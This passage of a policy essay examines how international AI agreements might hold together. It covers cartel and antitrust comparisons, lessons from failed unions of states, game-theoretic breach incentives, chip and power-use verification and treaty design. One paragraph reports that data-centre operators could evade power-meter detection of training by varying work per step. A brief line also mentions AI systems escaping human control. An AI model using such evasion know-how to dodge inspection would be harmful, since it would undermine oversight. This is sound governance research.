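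Long-lived cartels work hard to detect cheating. Producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, reported their monthly sales to one another, and a company that sold more than its share was supposed to buy from one that had sold less. In a 2011 study of international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with compensation plans were less likely to break up, while those that punished suspected cheats were more likely to, perhaps because a cartel that needs to punish anyone is already in trouble. These findings come largely from cartels that authorities caught, so the most successful ones may be missing from the data.

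Cartel members also profit from restraint, because limiting output raises prices. An AI company that delays training saves some computing costs, but it may lose customers to a rival with a better model, along with the income to train its next one. A pause would therefore be harder for rival developers to sustain than a price agreement was for chemical companies, even with equally good monitoring.

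### The competition-law obstacle

The comparison with cartels also raises a legal problem. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States, and a joint promise to delay new products could be one. Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. In September, the head of Cohere, a smaller AI company, was already alleging a "cartel" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

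Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 an American association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Agreements about the pace of technology can also break the law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting guilt. An AI pause would instead aim to protect the public, but a court would still have to decide whether that mattered.

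White House approval would give the companies limited protection from competition lawsuits. In 1940, oil companies told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known of and encouraged their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Court held that officials could not authorise what Congress had forbidden. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, helps lead President Trump's AI task force and might choose not to bring a case. But state governments and private companies could still sue, and a later administration might decide to bring a case.

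Companies have safer options under competition law. They can jointly set technical standards for testing, provided the standards aren't a cover for limiting output. They can also lobby together for a law that slows everyone down. And each can delay a model alone, as long as it decides independently. Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as unilateral, which fits this last option. But a unilateral delay gives Anthropic no right to check what OpenAI is doing or to claim compensation if OpenAI carries on. Unless Congress grants an exemption, competition law makes it risky for AI companies to copy the arrangements that helped cartels last.

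### Can a profession take the place of a nation?

AI researchers at rival companies often have more in common with one another than with their employers' shareholders. They read the same papers, attend the same conferences and change jobs frequently. If they feel loyal to a profession with its own standards, they might hold their companies to a commitment that the companies have no financial or legal reason to keep.

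The best precedent comes from biology. In July 1974 a group of prominent scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers appear to have respected the pause until a conference at Asilomar, California, worked out safety rules the following February. But most of them worked at universities, and a delay of a few months didn't threaten any company's share price. The US government also soon attached safety guidelines to its research grants, so the field depended on professional restraint alone for only a short time.

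Staff at AI companies can influence their employers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse military drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. They succeeded within days. They were acting out of loyalty to him and their company, and perhaps to protect the value of their shares. The same loyalty could lead staff to support a chief executive who wanted to break an agreement with a rival.

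*Pacing the Frontier* is different because its signatories came from competing companies, but signing it required little of them. Employees who sign a letter asking all companies to slow down may keep working as hard as before until that happens, for the same reason their employers do.

Researchers may be more useful as witnesses than as enforcers, since a company can hardly begin a large training run without many of them knowing. But they need to be able to speak to someone outside the company. Under Apollo's terms for assessing OpenAI, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits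 the findings.

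## Where does the comparison between AI bodies and unions of states fail?

Jamaicans voted to leave the West Indies Federation partly because they feared federal taxes, and Malaysia separated from Singapore partly over the ethnic balance of its population. An AI body wouldn't need to tax incomes or merge electorates, so the failed unions may make international AI governance look harder than it is. But a member that broke an AI agreement might gain a technological lead that the others couldn't reverse, an advantage Jamaica could never have gained by leaving the federation.

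### What an AI body can leave alone

An AI body could do its work without moving people across borders, which several EU members refused to accept in 2015, or spending one region's taxes in another, as the Central African Federation did with Northern Rhodesia's copper revenue. Such obligations depend heavily on fellow feeling, so members can commit more easily without them. This advantage may shrink as AI becomes more important to the economy. A rule that kept a model off the market could eliminate jobs in one country and protect them in another, and the country that lost jobs would want compensation.

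AI bodies also benefit because few states and companies matter. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects international rules to concentrate on the five to ten largest developers. Many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear-related product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An American state in the 1780s could excuse its unpaid bills by pointing to a dozen other states, but a country in a two-country agreement can't make that excuse. But each member is also harder to replace. The World Health Organization can adapt to losing the United States, whereas an agreement to slow AI development would be worth little without both the United States and China.

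A shared danger might hold an AI body together, as outside threats sometimes did for unions. In Parent's theory, the threat has to be intense, indefinite and shared equally by all members. AI systems that escaped human control could meet all three conditions, but only if leaders believed in the danger. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the British research institute Chatham House, argues that allies and rivals disagree even over basic facts about AI.

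The comparison also fails because an invading army comes from outside a union, while the members of an AI body would be building the danger themselves. Each might trust its own models more than its rival's. According to Fudan University, the White House accused groups based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale before the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Beijing then presented a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. If each government sees the other's AI as the main threat, the danger gives both a reason to develop their own AI faster.

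### A lead that lasts

In the repeated game, even a very patient member would break the agreement for a permanent lead, but a temporary lead is less destructive. Take the modest agreement, which gives a member 3 in each period for complying and 5 in the period when it breaches. Suppose the member then receives 4 for k periods, while its lead lasts, and 1 in every period after that. Compared with complying, it gains 2 at once and 1 in each of the next k periods, then loses 2 in every later period. Compliance pays if the losses are at least as large as the gains:

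2dᵏ⁺¹/(1 − d) ≥ 2 + d + d² + … + dᵏ

This simplifies to 3dᵏ⁺¹ + d ≥ 2.

| How long the lead lasts after the breach | Lowest d at which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| No lead | 0.50 |
| 1 period | 0.67 |
| 4 periods | 0.83 |
| 10 periods | 0.91 |
| Forever | None |

A one-time penalty would have to be worth at least 11, nearly four periods of the agreement's benefits, to deter a member with a d of 0.9 from taking a permanent lead. A smaller penalty would be enough if it continued. If the other members could withhold something worth 2 in every later period, the threshold for d would fall to 0.67.

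Some people in both governments seem to expect a lasting lead. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the goal of the US–China competition as a "superintelligence" that would give the winner an advantage its rivals could not match. This could happen if AI systems took over AI research, because a company with slightly better systems would then improve them faster. A shorter lead might also be worth having. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that extending the American lead over China would buy time to manage risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations.

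The record so far suggests that technological leads are short. Backovsky and Bryson point out in *Going Nuclear?* that the United States' nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. AI leads may be even harder to protect, because researchers change jobs and competitors can train their models on the answers of better ones. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

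This evidence is not very reassuring, though. Unlike a bomb, an AI model may help to design its successor, and most of the record dates from when people did nearly all the research. Leaders also act on what they expect, so a president who wrongly believed that the next model would bring a permanent lead would be as tempted to break an agreement as one who was right.

### Old rules and private companies

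The speed of AI development makes commitment harder. Belfield expected a new generation of models every one to two years, which would give inspectors time to keep up, but according to METR, Anthropic alone trained three within a few months of 2026. The International Atomic Energy Agency took about thirteen years after its founding to settle on a standard inspection agreement.

Many proposed agreements apply only above a threshold of computing power, and governments have often begun extra scrutiny at 10²⁶ operations in a training run. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computing, so a fixed threshold misses more of the dangerous systems. Members might then follow every rule and still get less safety, which would give them less reason to stay.

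The main actors in AI are also private companies, which know far more about the models than the governments that would sign the agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, which they say is less than the major AI developers spend in a week. Companies can lobby against inspections, as American drug companies did in the 1990s when governments were negotiating checks on compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The drug companies feared losing trade secrets.

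But a government can fine a company or cut off its electricity, and nobody could do that to Jamaica. The oil-pollution treaty worked because ports could detain private tankers. Private ownership probably makes an AI agreement harder to negotiate, but it could make it easier to enforce if the governments involved wanted to.

### What inspectors could check

Compliance is harder to verify for AI bodies than it was for most unions. Members of those unions could see an unpaid bill or a closed border, but an AI developer can break a promise inside an ordinary-looking building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the checking of AI chips into three tasks.

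| Task | Main methods | Where they become weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the chips at declared sites | Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, repeating declared work | Costs rise as more sites need watching |
| Track newly made chips | Following each chip from factory to data centre | Thefts of small quantities, and perhaps secret factories one day |
| Find hidden sites | Satellites, sales records, informants | Below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips |

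They consider the first two tasks feasible but expect the search for hidden sites to fail as dangerous capabilities come to require fewer chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but the facilities it has identified hold only 15% of the total. It looked only for large facilities and relied on public sources, so governments could surely find more. If governments also tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden chips only when a country joined.

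Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They conclude that nobody can yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort could make this possible. The two assessments differ partly because Koopmanschap and Barten ask only what is technically feasible and assume that inspectors have continuous access to the chips. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training across many small sites, and that armies and intelligence agencies will want to hide their work. The solution Harack and colleagues propose requires special hardware in data centres and a separate, jointly verified data centre that can check the work without revealing secrets. Even after five years, they expect only limited verification of AI weapons.

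Inspectors could do some fairly simple checks at a declared site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, suggests counting chips by their identification numbers and comparing a building's power use with what those chips should use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would borrow the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design, here to find hidden rooms. It warns that training spread across thousands of consumer devices would undermine checks that focus on AI chips.

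Power meters might also reveal what the chips are doing. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that power use alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gave a false-alarm rate. Six months later, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, published rates from a simulation. Their method looks for the regular rhythm of training steps in a building's power use. It caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator who varied the amount of work in each step could escape up to 73% of five-minute checks, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day.

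These results are encouraging because a member gains less from a breach that others can discover within a day. But Kimpson and colleagues tested their method on simulated data centres, where it had to distinguish training from running finished models, not from forecasting the climate. A meter also can't help at a site that inspectors don't know about.

It is even harder to check whether the work done on a chip was allowed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of how a cluster of chips was used, but leaves open how to judge whether that use followed the rules. New training methods and data are harder to track than chips. Testing a finished model may require access to secrets, and Wilkinson and colleagues think China can't accept outside access to its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

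### Three deeper proposals

How much the differences matter depends on what an AI body does. Belfield describes three international institutions that would demand much more of governments than any existing AI body does: an inspection agency, an agreement on advanced chips and a joint laboratory.

The inspection agency would be at the same level as the IAEA. It would set common standards, check that developers followed them and help members benefit from AI. Belfield would start with published documents and remote monitoring, and add data centre inspections later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give governments a reason to accept supervision by letting them keep using their chips as long as inspectors could verify that the use was safe.

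Such an agency would cost taxpayers little, so it could probably operate without much public attention until it ordered a popular company to stop a training run. The company's employees and customers might ask why foreigners should decide, and the government would need either public consent or a very good reason to obey. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. Excluding China would make agreement easier but leave out the rival whose conduct worries the members most.

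His Secure Chips Agreement would ban exports of the most advanced chips to countries that the agency had not certified. It would combine inspections with a trade penalty like the one in the Montreal Protocol. Only a few exporters would need to take part, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Advanced chips go out of date quickly, so a country couldn't simply stockpile them and leave. Losing access to new chips would be the continuing penalty needed to sustain cooperation in a repeated game, and it would be strong against a country that depended on imports.

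The threat of losing access to advanced chips would be weaker against China, which already lacks that access because of American export controls in place since October 2022. Belfield argues that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain it. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report whose leaders came from Beijing and Cambridge, argues that such controls have failed to stop the spread of AI and that zero-sum thinking makes countries less willing to cooperate. A country shut out of the market also has a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually remove the penalty. Loyalty would matter among the exporting countries when their chipmakers lost sales, because Dutch or South Korean workers might wonder why they should lose their jobs to protect an American lead.

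The joint laboratory would be on the same rung as CERN, but it would be far more expensive and have military uses. Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and private companies. He estimated that by 2030 its largest training run could use 5 gigawatts, enough for a city of a million people, and require a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments would probably borrow the money, which would put pressure on them to raise taxes or cut other spending. This would bring back the arguments about redistribution that an AI body was supposed to avoid.

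Control of the joint project would be just as contentious. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions, while allies could object or withdraw but would have no formal vote. CERN, by contrast, gives every member a vote. Syria's experience in the United Arab Republic suggests that even a strong shared identity may not persuade a junior partner to accept having little say. Belfield also thinks advanced AI could change society so profoundly that developing it would require democratic consent. He ranks the joint project above a private or national one for legitimacy, but last for feasibility.

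Harack and colleagues find that agreements to pool resources are already verifiable, because members of a joint institution can see how it uses their money. The joint laboratory would therefore be the easiest of the three to verify, but probably the hardest to sustain without public consent. It would reassure outsiders less than members. Belfield argues that the United States could hardly plan a surprise attack in secret with so many partners, but China might see the laboratory as an alliance against it.

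### Would a crisis help?

No government has yet agreed to any of these proposals. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis, because lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. They give several examples:

- After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, governments agreed on safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.
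- After the financial crisis of 2007–08, they created the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks.
- In 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but international rules changed little.

They also discuss two counterexamples. The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people but led to few lasting international arrangements, and climate change has produced promises that fall short of the problem. They conclude that a crisis is more likely to bring lasting reform if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist.

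These conditions are plausible, but they come from a few cases that the researchers chose because they were crises, so they can't show how often governments cooperate without a crisis. Countries set up CERN and Intelsat to pursue opportunities they couldn't easily pursue alone, rather than to respond to accidents. One of the report's own examples, the 2016 extension of the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (another group of chemicals used in refrigeration), also fits poorly. A draft had been ready for years while governments waited for political agreement, which they reached without a sudden disaster.

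Agreements that follow a crisis may also be shallow. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted two treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping one another respond, but neither required anyone to close an unsafe reactor. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not lead even to treaties like these, though the companies signed a voluntary accord two months later.

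Backovsky and Bryson accept that nuclear governance often followed crises, but they deny that governments learned only from their mistakes. They also argue that governments can't take as long to set up a control system for AI as they took to set up the IAEA for nuclear technology. A serious accident might settle the dispute about whether AI is dangerous. But it could also convince each government that it had to control the technology before its rival did, and governments would still be tempted to seek a lasting lead.

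### Making promises harder to break

Some of these problems are partly matters of design. The table compares four remedies that governments could write into an agreement before a crisis.

| Remedy | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Gives other members time to respond before one leaves | A secret breach comes without notice |
| Jointly held assets | A member that leaves loses something valuable | The host country may seize them |
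| Automatic review | Keeps the rules up to date | Members may use it to reopen the whole bargain |
| Domestic law | Binds companies and outlasts a change of leader | Legislatures can repeal it |

The notice period for withdrawal should be longer than a member needs to gain a useful lead. Three months, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, might be too short for AI. Inspectors would also need to keep their access until the notice period ended, and the agreement should prevent a member from reusing an old notice, as North Korea tried to do.

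Jointly held assets address the problem of a lasting lead better, because a member that left would continue to lose their benefits. Ordinary shared property offers limited protection, as East Africans learned when Tanzania impounded Kenyan aircraft. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. Other chips would slow down or stop unless they received regular permission to continue. A country that seized such chips would gain little if its engineers couldn't disable the controls. Chipmakers would need time to develop these features, and older chips would lack them.

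Automatic review could help AI agreements keep up with the speed of AI development. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how regulators score the world's largest banks and automatically apply closer supervision and higher capital requirements to those that cross a threshold. An AI agreement could similarly require more inspections once a model passed a certain test. Members would have to agree on the tests in advance, but they wouldn't need to negotiate a new treaty each time. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend drafting treaties in separate parts that governments can combine to suit a particular crisis.

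Domestic law is the most important remedy for private companies, and Belfield's proposals start there. He would require developers to notify their government before a large training run, report on their data centres and share the results of safety tests. The international agency would then check rules that national regulators already enforced, and those rules would not automatically lapse if a president withdrew from the agreement. But this protection depends on independent courts, and China's courts answer to the Communist Party. The same promise could therefore constrain an American president more than a Chinese leader, which might make Congress reluctant to pass the law.
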